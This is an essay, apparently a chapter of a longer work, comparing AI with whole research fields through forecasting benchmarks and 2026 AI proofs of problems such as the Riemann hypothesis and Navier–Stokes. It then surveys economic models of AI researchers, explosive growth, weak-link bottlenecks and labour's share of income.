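*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) gave the same 200 questions to language models, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.096, the public's 0.121 and the best model's forecasts 0.122, where lower is better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, on a version of the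 score that adjusts for difficulty. The public's median had dropped to 22nd place. The institute extrapolated that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By that estimate the two should be about even now, but the estimate is weaker evidence than a measured result would be.

The superforecasters' score is the median of a group's forecasts, which usually beats most of the individual forecasters. An AI will therefore tend to pass the typical superforecaster before it passes the group's median. Pooling models' forecasts helps too. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the median of 12 models with the median of 925 people on 31 questions. The models scored 0.20 and the people 0.19, too close to tell which group was better. But the models leaned toward answering yes, and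 taking their median can't remove an error they share.

Superforecasters did badly on at least one question about AI itself. After AI solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, they put the chance of another such solution by the end of the year at 10% (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It came on November 20, giving their forecast a Brier score of 0.81. One miss proves little, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that the problem would be solved in 2050.

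### What an open problem tests

Open problems can test an AI against a whole field, which exams against individuals cannot do, because everyone in the field is free to work on them and the rewards are large. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, has offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems since 2000. An AI that solves an open problem has done what the whole field had not managed, usually with the same published literature to draw on.

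However, a problem that has been open for eighty years has not had eighty years of steady work. The definition of superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues requires an AI to beat about 200,000 expert-years on a single problem. If fifty people had each spent a year on a conjecture, an AI that settled it would have beaten one four-thousandth of that. Even famous problems may get little attention. According to Howlett, in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, most serious mathematicians would never have tried to make progress on the Riemann hypothesis, because they expected to waste their time. Researchers sometimes also stop looking for something because they think it doesn't exist. Quanta Magazine describes an object that mathematicians struggled to find, arguably because an influential 1996 paper had asserted that it couldn't exist. Alpöge publicised an argument that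 it does, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

Reports of solved problems also leave out failures. OpenAI announced results on 377 problems in October. That would be a very high success rate if its models had attempted 500 problems and a low one if they had attempted 100,000, but the 377 proofs would be equally valuable in both cases.

A less obvious weakness of comparisons on open problems is that people score zero by definition. Suppose a field has 100 problems and people have solved 90 of them. An AI starting from nothing might solve 50 of those 90 and 5 of the other 10. Reporters would hear that AI had beaten the entire field on five problems, yet people would still be ahead by 90 to 55. A fair comparison would include the solved problems, but a model has usually read their solutions. The February test got around this well by using problems whose solutions mathematicians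 had found but not yet published, though much stronger models have appeared since.

Finally, people choose the problems. In some subjects, most of the work is finding a question that is precise enough to answer and important enough to matter. When people give an AI a famous conjecture, they supply that part of the work.

### From unit distances to 3-SAT

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*, so that it eventually stays below *n* raised to any fixed exponent above 1, such as *n*^1.01. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed exponent above 1, arbitrarily large sets of points can exceed that limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated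 reasoning...* (2026). In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

Several more examples came in July. The Jacobian conjecture, then 87 years old, is that if a map built from polynomials multiplies small volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must undo it. On July 20, Alpöge posted a counterexample that Anthropic's model Fable had found while "working alone", according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. It shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that anyone can verify it very quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. For most of a century,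 the field had therefore missed a counterexample that was short and easy to check.

The same month, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a model OpenAI sells to the public, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about fifty years old. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. Humans contributed only the choice of problem and a sentence of instructions. The prompt required at least eight hours of work before giving up was an option, but the model produced a proof after one.

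On October 26 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed around 1999. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* statements that may each be true or false, and conditions that each mention up to three of them. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes up to 2^*n* attempts, and people had found methods that need roughly 1.31^*n* steps. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps any method needs must grow at least as fast as some fixed number above 1 raised to the power *n*. OpenAI's AI found a method that, for every such number, takes fewer steps once *n* is large enough. Lance Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the proof is computer-checked and that researchers posted simpler versions within days.

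Anthropic also had the result, and says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. This fits Merton's idea of a multiple discovery, except that both discoverers were machines. It suggests that any sufficiently strong model could have found the algorithm that year, when people had not found it in a quarter of a century. But people had put much of their effort into using the hypothesis as an assumption to show that other problems must be hard, and probably few of them were trying to overturn it.

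### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since at least Jean Leray's work in 1934, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether the equations can break down. This question became one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced on September 8 that an internal model had solved it, using thousands of agents that exchanged messages for 88 hours. In *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Howlett reports that a mathematician compared the result to the computer Deep Blue beating Kasparov in 1997, though Deep Blue had to beat only one person.

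Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Alpöge were also working on the problem, and said they had developed related work partly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that they thought this work might have influenced the AI's proof without attribution. OpenAI denied any connection with other research, according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026). On September 11, twenty-five Fields medallists signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of understanding.

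Both sides had a stake, since Alpöge works for OpenAI's chief rival. Without OpenAI's internal records, outsiders can't determine whether the pair's work reached the model. If it did, the September proof was partly theirs, and it shows less about what AI can do without the latest human ideas. If it did not, a group of agents made much the same progress as two mathematicians with AI assistance at about the same time, and the agents published first. Either way, the AI built on methods people had recently developed, and its lead over the best human effort was probably short. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

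The way AI labs credit their papers makes it harder to tell what the AI did and what people did. Quanta Magazine reports that since May OpenAI has put only the company's name on its mathematical papers, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Readers who see only "OpenAI" on a paper can't tell whether a number theorist spent a month guiding the model, and they would need to know that to treat the paper as evidence about AI. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which calls for people to disclose their use of AI and to keep credit and responsibility with humans.

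### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. He conjectured that every zero (an input for which the function returns zero) with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½. If the real parts of these zeros never exceed some number θ, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below *x* is wrong by at most about *x*^θ, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. With θ = ½ and *x* equal to a trillion, this bound is on the order of a million.

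AI reached the full proof after two lesser results. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner contributed little beyond encouragement. Two mathematicians at the company then validated the paper, and two outside experts examined it. The proof combined recent work by Aryan and by a team of four other mathematicians with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000.

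The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Howlett that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the AI seemed to have supplied one, but he saw no way to prove the hypothesis itself with such methods. A proportion can't bound θ, because the other zeros could lie anywhere. Even a proportion of 100% would not be enough, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of the total in the limit, as perfect squares do among the whole numbers.

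The second result did bound θ. The problems OpenAI settled on October 6 included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the claim that θ is some fixed number less than 1. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker one. Mathematicians had expected any proof to need new concepts, but this one introduced none. It relied on unsuspected connections between old ones, some of them from techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. Human experts have since worked through the proof.

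On November 20 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and the corresponding statement for a wider family called Dirichlet *L*-functions. The work took less than six weeks, according to Dawan News' *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), so they probably began after OpenAI released its weaker result. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no ordinary paper.

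Checking took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one experts had already written into Lean's standard library of mathematics. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all the files compiled and a second, independently written checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and statements.

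It is much less clear how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he had kept up until then. Experts can't reconstruct the division from his note, because they can't make sense of the argument it sketches. Quanta Magazine judged that this proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it, but nobody knows whether Claude would have found it under Sumner's supervision. For the human obsolescence test, the August result is therefore better evidence of what AI can do with almost no human guidance, and the November proof is better evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together.

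A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released another proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had begun twelve years earlier and written without AI. It is about 900 pages long and covers a wider class of functions than Alpöge and Claude's proof. Masullo knew it had gaps and had hoped to spend another year on it. Within eight hours, people using AI had found errors in the draft. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said these would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof.

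Six weeks' work solved a problem that had been open for 167 years. How far AI was ahead of the field depends partly on whether Masullo can repair his draft. If he can, one person working alone was perhaps a year or two from a more general theorem, and AI brought the result forward by that much. If he can't, the field wasn't close to a proof, and Tao's guess of 2050 may have been reasonable for a world with slower progress in AI.

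### An enzyme system found twice

In a more modest case from biology, Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use to cut up viral DNA and biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as one person works in ten years full-time. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does, and finding out requires experiments, which are slower than the search.

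Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot access them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

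If Mestre is right that the findings match, the agents equalled one university team but did not surpass the field. They also relied heavily on the field's work, since biologists had spent decades collecting and sequencing the DNA in those databases. The speed is still impressive, and a company that can repeat such a search every day might soon find things that no university team has.

In both the enzyme case and the Navier–Stokes dispute, researchers had given unpublished work to a company's AI before the company announced something similar. Both companies deny that this made any difference, and nobody has shown that it did. But as more scientists use these systems, their operators will hold a growing share of each field's unfinished ideas. That will make it harder to establish, in any test against a whole field, that an AI found something independently.

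### What AI has and has not beaten

Some of the AI results of 2026 came from combining things that different people already knew. The August paper joined three lines of research, and the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis joined several more. The information scientist Don Swanson described this opportunity in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). One group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, have unusually thick blood. Hardly anyone read both, so nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment. Researchers in a field together know more than any one of them can use, and they are poor at pooling it. An AI that has read most of the literature can therefore beat the field at this kind of work without having better ideas than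 its best members.

That would still meet the standard of outperforming a collective, but it wouldn't show that AI can supply concepts nobody has had. Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It will take months of study to learn which of these the November proof contains.

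In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates writes that the proof marks the point at which AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. This is fair for proving theorems that people have already stated, although a number theorist took part. Williams suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The enzyme search is limited evidence against this view, because searching a database is also work that a computer can do without handling anything physical.

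AI's work is also becoming harder to separate from the field's. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose that AI contributed, according to Quanta Magazine, and the true share is probably higher. Masullo's draft may be one of the last major attempts on a famous problem made without AI, though mathematicians used AI to look for mistakes in it. Future comparisons will mostly be between AI working alone and people working with AI.

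The Millennium problems are probably the best available record of how AI compares with a whole research field. The Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list of seven in 2000, so nobody could choose the problems to suit a language model or count only the successes. From then until the end of 2025, people solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in work he posted in 2002 and 2003. In 2026 AI solved one of the remaining six and helped to solve another. These numbers are tiny, and the AI had a quarter-century of additional human work to build on.

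P versus NP, which is also on the list, remains open. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The new algorithm for 3-SAT does not settle this. A method that took 2^√*n* steps would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis but still be too slow, since 2^√*n* eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but most of them had also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

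## Economic models of AI as a researcher

Economists have a formula for what all the world's researchers produce together. They call it the idea production function:

New ideas per year = *c* × *S*^*p* × *A*^*q*

Here *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas and *c* is a constant. An idea in this sense is anything that lets people produce more from the same labour and materials, so economists usually track *A* through productivity. *A* therefore includes a better catalyst but not a novel, and it includes a theorem only once someone finds a use for it.

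If *p* is below 1, researchers duplicate some of each other's work. At *p* = 0.5, four times as many researchers find only twice as many ideas. The exponent *q* describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. If *q* is positive, past discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, researchers become less productive because the easy ideas have already been found. If *q* is below 1, a fixed number of researchers adds a smaller and smaller percentage to the stock of ideas each year. This is what economists mean when they say that ideas are getting harder to find.

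The formula treats humanity as one research workforce. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2021) points out that growth in Luxembourg and Singapore doesn't depend only on their own few researchers, because ideas are nonrival and spread across borders. *S* should therefore count researchers everywhere, without singling out the best scientist alive. An AI that can do research adds to *S*.

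### Why growth needs more and more researchers

To get the growth rate of ideas, divide the formula by *A*, which gives *c* × *S*^*p* × *A*^(*q* − 1). This rate stays constant only if *S*^*p* grows as fast as *A*^(1 − *q*), so *p* times the growth of *S* must equal (1 − *q*) times the growth of *A*. In the long run, then:

Growth of ideas = *p* × (growth of *S*)/(1 − *q*)

If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of ideas falls toward zero. A single increase in their number, however large, speeds up growth only for a while. Suppose *p* is 1, *q* is −2 and the workforce grows by 3% a year, so ideas grow by 1% a year. If the workforce suddenly becomes ten times as large and then keeps growing at 3%, the growth rate of ideas jumps to 10%. It falls to about 3% after ten years and eventually returns to 1%. The stock of ideas ends up 2.15 times (the cube root of 10) as large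 as it would otherwise have been.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates how quickly research has become harder. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. By this measure, the American research workforce grew 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while productivity growth fell by nearly half, so each researcher produced about one forty-first as much growth as before. The paper's best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

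The pattern varies between fields. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that new US drug approvals per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to a fifth of their 1970 level by 2014. By one measure, research on cotton yields became more productive.

For the whole economy, Jones estimates (1 − *q*)/*p* at about 3. The data determine only this ratio, because either a lower *p* or a lower *q* would explain why more researchers did not bring faster growth. If *p* is 1, *q* is about −2, which means past discoveries have made even the next idea of the same size harder to find. For Moore's law the ratio is about 0.2, because an 18-fold increase in researchers accompanied a roughly million-fold increase in transistors per chip.

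### Less able researchers and longer training

The most talented people tend to go into research first, so average ability may fall as the workforce grows. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that this accounts for a substantial part of the decline in research productivity. They put the fall in average ability at between 37% and 53% in a later version of their abstract, which the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) quotes in *A golden age of science is coming*.

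Even a halving of ability would explain only a modest part of a 41-fold decline, although the two estimates may not cover the same years. It would lower the ratio, though. A halving over 75 years is about 0.9% a year, and Bloom and colleagues had already tested a similar correction. The ratio fell to 2.5 when they assumed that the wage of an equally able graduate had risen 1% a year faster than their data showed.

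Another explanation is the burden of knowledge, which the economist Benjamin Jones described in a 2009 paper. Humanity's knowledge can grow without limit, but every person starts from nothing and has one career in which to learn some of it. As knowledge accumulates, new researchers have more to learn before they can add to it, so they study longer, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. Jones found that the age at which American inventors received their first patent was rising by more than half a year per decade. The idea production function includes this drawback of cumulative culture in *q* without showing it separately.

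### Letting AI count as researchers

With a ratio of 3, a human workforce that grows by 3% a year produces about 1% growth in ideas. An AI workforce could grow much faster. Genewein and colleagues estimated that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a constant budget would buy four times as many AI researchers each year. Under the formula, ideas would then grow by about 59% a year (a continuously compounded rate of ln 4 divided by 3, or about 46%). Productivity would double every eighteen months, whereas US income per person takes 35 years to double at the 2% annual growth of the past 150 years.

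Suppose the world has ten million human researchers, whose number grows by 3% a year, and AI that does the work of 10,000 more, an amount that quadruples every year. Hardly anyone would notice the change at first, since AI would still make up less than 6% of the workforce after three years. It would pass the human researchers a little after the fifth year, and after ten years people would make up about 0.1% of the total. If they all stopped work then, the flow of new ideas would fall by 0.1% or less, even if no AI had ever done better than an ordinary researcher. This matters for the choice between the individual and collective standards, because an AI that matches one person can replace the whole workforce if there is enough of it.

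These results assume that AI can do every research task. If people still have to implant the electrodes or interview the patients, adding people and AI together in *S* is wrong, because neither can do the research alone. The calculation also assumes that costs will keep falling at the same rate for ten years, which is not guaranteed.

AI would matter even if it grew more slowly. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950. The rest came from changes that can't go on forever, such as more education and a rising share of people in research. He also argues that better researchers can't replace more researchers indefinitely, because people can spend only so many years at school. If the world's population stops growing, the formula implies that long-run growth stops too. An AI workforce that merely kept *S* growing at its old rate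 would prevent that. The limit on schooling doesn't apply to AI, since developers can keep training better models, although nobody knows how long the improvements will continue.

### A golden age or a new shortage

Smith argued in October 2026 that AI removes both limits on human research. If an AI agent can work as an autonomous researcher, the number of researchers depends on how many chips and data centres people build rather than on birth rates or graduate schools. Even if large groups of agents work together poorly on one problem, he says, they can work on many problems in parallel. AI also avoids the burden of knowledge. It can absorb a whole literature quickly, move to a new field more easily than a person can, and show human scientists where the frontier is. Smith adds that discoveries grow the economy, which pays for more research. So he expects the next few decades to be extraordinary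 for science, although he accepts that AI might eventually run into diminishing returns.

Smith is probably right about training, because companies can copy a trained model. Ekerdt and Wu's finding also supports his case, since the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. If the ratio is 2.5 instead of 3, for instance, the yearly increase in ideas from the quadrupling workforce is 74% instead of 59%.

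But when researchers become plentiful, laboratories, clinical trials and telescopes become scarce. The idea production function has no term for them because in the past they grew along with the number of researchers. An AI workforce that quadrupled every year would soon outgrow them. Smith's examples include Anthropic's drug-development partnerships, which have produced about 35,000 antibody designs but are still largely preclinical. Producing another 35,000 designs would not show whether the first ones help patients. Smith can answer that a richer economy will build more laboratories and that AI will waste fewer experiments. Both would help, but neither would shorten a five-year trial to one year. His golden age seems most likely in subjects where checking a result takes little time or equipment. It has arguably begun in mathematics but may come later in medicine.

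Some economists have left scientific advances by AI out of their forecasts. Daron Acemoglu did so in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) because he thought large ones unlikely within ten years. The mathematical results of 2026 make that omission harder to defend, though they have not yet shown up in productivity figures.

### When growth explodes

Cheaper computing is a product of research, so AI researchers could discover ways to run more AI researchers. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined this feedback in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They distinguished growth rates that keep rising from output that becomes infinite at a definite date. The second case arises in a model if each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, infinitely many fit into twenty. No real economy could do this, so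 economists read such a result as a sign that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

A simplified version of their analysis assumes that AI does all research and that the number of AI researchers grows *m* times as fast as the stock of ideas. Growth then rises over time if and only if *m* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*p*, which is about 3 for the whole economy.

If people invest a constant share of income in machines, *m* is 1/(1 − *α*), where *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. With *α* at one-third, a common assumption, *m* is only 1.5. Automating research completely would therefore not be enough to make growth explode. Machines would also have to take over so much ordinary production that the owners of capital received more than two-thirds of all income.

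The answer is different for computing. If AI did all research on chips, and each doubling of chip density doubled the number of AI researchers that the same money could run, *m* would be 1, far above the ratio of 0.2 for Moore's law. Each doubling would then take 57% as long as the last. If the first took two years, density would become infinite in less than five. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms and new factories take years to build, so this result is a good reason to distrust the formula far outside the conditions in which economists estimated it. The calculation also suggests that any acceleration would begin in computing and spread unevenly.

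More recent simulations by Jones and Christopher Tonetti allow for gradual automation in the production of both goods and ideas. Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly", because weak links hold it back for decades.

### AI as a way to search

In those models AI adds to the number of researchers. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl instead considered how AI could help people find useful combinations of existing ideas. A researcher who knows 20 ideas can form about a million combinations, and one who knows 40 can form about a trillion. Almost all are useless. The difficulty is knowing enough of the relevant ideas and picking out the few combinations worth trying, and AI can help with both.

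Their model includes the ordinary idea production function as a special case. If the number of discoveries depends on the logarithm of the number of combinations, doubling the number of accessible ideas only doubles the number of discoveries. In that case, an AI that gives researchers access to more of the literature raises *q*, even if *S* doesn't change. If *q* rose enough to reduce the ratio from 3 to 2, a human workforce growing by 3% a year would produce 1.5% growth in ideas instead of 1%. AI would then make scientists more productive without replacing any of them. If discoveries rise faster than the logarithm, growth eventually explodes, because the number of combinations increases so quickly.

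In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), the same three economists modeled testing explicitly. An AI ranks the candidates, and scientists test them in that order. If one compound in 1,000 works, a chemist who tests them at random needs about 500 tests on average. If the AI ranks the right compound twentieth on average, the chemist needs 20. Projects that were once too expensive become worthwhile, so demand for people who run tests may rise. But a laboratory with money for only five tests will usually still fail. The economists conclude that much of the benefit may be lost without investment in testing.

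This account fits the AI results that joined existing lines of mathematical research, such as the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It fits less well where a computer can verify each attempt, because the search then needs few people before or after it, and the AI is again an additional researcher.

### Who loses work first

The simple formula can't predict which researchers AI would replace first, since *S* counts them all alike. *Genius on Demand* (2025), by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, separates knowledge workers into two kinds. Routine workers apply existing knowledge, so they have to guess when a question differs from those already answered. Geniuses can work out new answers, at a cost that rises with the distance from what people already know. In this sense, a family doctor who treats an unusual patient by analogy with more typical ones does routine work, while a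 researcher who works out the mechanism of the patient's disease does genius work.

In the model, scarce geniuses work mainly on questions near the edges of a field. Routine workers can handle many of the questions that lie between known answers, because the answers on either side limit how wrong they can be. When less efficient AI geniuses become available, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage is greatest. If AI geniuses become plentiful and nearly as efficient as human ones, they may displace routine workers completely, because informed guesses are no longer needed when correct answers are easy to get.

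So ordinary experts may be most at risk, even if AI never surpasses the best scientists. That should worry most researchers, who spend much of their time applying known methods to slightly new cases. The prediction that the best scientists will stay ahead is less secure, because it assumes that AI gets worse faster than people do as questions move away from existing knowledge. But famous open problems were among the first research questions that AI solved in 2026, although they may have been closer to existing knowledge than they seemed, since several of the proofs relied on recent human methods. In either case, the early-career mathematicians in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues have reason to fear the model's prediction, because many people learn to do original research by doing routine work.

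### What people earn when AI can do everything

Older growth models could not show machines reducing workers' share of income. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that the standard formula fixed that share in advance, so new technology raised wages and profits by the same proportion. Economists later adopted formulas in which the share can change.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which the economy could do without. As computing power grows, computers take over all the bottleneck work, probably including most of science, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Growth then depends on how fast computing power expands and no longer on the size of the human population.

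In this economy, people's wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a postdoctoral researcher cost twenty times as much as an AI that did identical work, the researcher's pay would fall until the two cost the same, regardless of how much the researcher had contributed to mathematics.

Wages need not fall to zero, because computing power has other uses and employers would still pay people to do work that frees it up. But labour's share of total income approaches zero as computing power grows. Suppose a certain number of computers can do work worth as much as all the work people do. In an economy with that many computers, labour earns half of all income. With a thousand times as many, labour earns about 0.1%, even if every worker is paid the same as before. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by the same 0.1%, which explains Restrepo's title.

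By the human obsolescence test, people in this economy would be very nearly obsolete, although all of them might still have jobs. Their wages would not necessarily be enough to live well on. They would compete with the computers' owners for land and energy, and if the owners bid up the price of both, the same wage would buy less. How well people lived would depend largely on who owned the computers.

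## Why the tasks left to people can limit replacement

Restrepo's result holds only if computers can do every task needed for growth. If people still have to do even one of those tasks, that task limits the output of the whole process, however well machines do the rest.

Suppose each of a laboratory's projects needs a question, a method, an experiment, a check of the result and approval from a safety committee. In a year the staff can think of 100 questions, design 60 methods, run 10 experiments and check 20 results, and the committee can approve 30 projects. The laboratory therefore finishes 10 projects. An AI that supplies unlimited questions and methods doesn't change this. If robots then remove the limit on experiments, the laboratory finishes 20 projects, because the staff can check only 20 results. If the AI also takes over the checking, the laboratory finishes 30, the most the committee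 can approve. Approval is then the only step people still do, but the laboratory can't finish any project without it.

Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

### How much the last tasks matter

The laboratory is an extreme case because no amount of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Usually some substitution is possible. For example, a chemist who chooses compounds more carefully needs fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution, *e*, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. It is 0 in the laboratory, and at any value below 1 every task remains essential.

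Suppose that tasks making up a share *s* of total cost become unlimited and free, while the amount of every other task stays the same. Then:

Output rises by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−*e*/(1 − *e*))

The formula comes from a standard production function, in which output raised to the power −(1 − *e*)/*e* equals a weighted sum of the amounts of all the tasks, each raised to the same power. Because the power is negative, a task's term shrinks as the amount of the task grows, and disappears when the amount is unlimited. Each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of total cost, so removing the terms for the unlimited tasks leaves 1 − *s* of the sum. Converting the sum back into output gives the formula. The table shows the factor for several elasticities.

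| Share of costs automated | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 37 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,300 |

At *e* = 0.5 the factor is 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% larger. Automating 90% of costs would increase output tenfold, and automating 99% would increase it a hundredfold. The last tasks matter most, because going from 98% to 99% doubles output, as does automating the first 50%.

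The formula leaves out what people do after AI takes over their tasks. Suppose scientists divide their time equally among ten tasks, none of which can make up for another, and AI takes over nine. With *e* = 0, the formula gives no gain in output. But if all the scientists can move to the tenth task, they will do ten times as much of it, and output will rise tenfold. The gain in output therefore depends on whether they have the skills and equipment for the remaining work, since a theorist, for example, can't readily take over a clinical trial.

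Weak links also affect pay, because once a task is unlimited and free, income goes to whoever does the remaining tasks. Radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Jones's explanation is that they do more than read scans. He argues that automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise its pay, while automating all of them lowers it, as he expects for Uber drivers. A scientist whose judgment a project still needs could likewise become better paid as AI takes over the other tasks, but colleagues who did only those tasks would not benefit.

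### What automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used this kind of production function to estimate how much American growth has come from automation. The latest draft, version 0.4 of March 29, is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti warn that its numbers may change. The numbers have already changed a good deal since February, when, according to Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, they credited automation with around half of past growth.

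Jones and Tonetti used official data on output, labour and capital for American private business from 1950 to 2023, and for agriculture and four other industries. No agency records how many tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks on which they spend the most labour. This is plausible because tasks that people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines.

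If automation means only the switch from a worker to a machine, it has contributed nothing to growth, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

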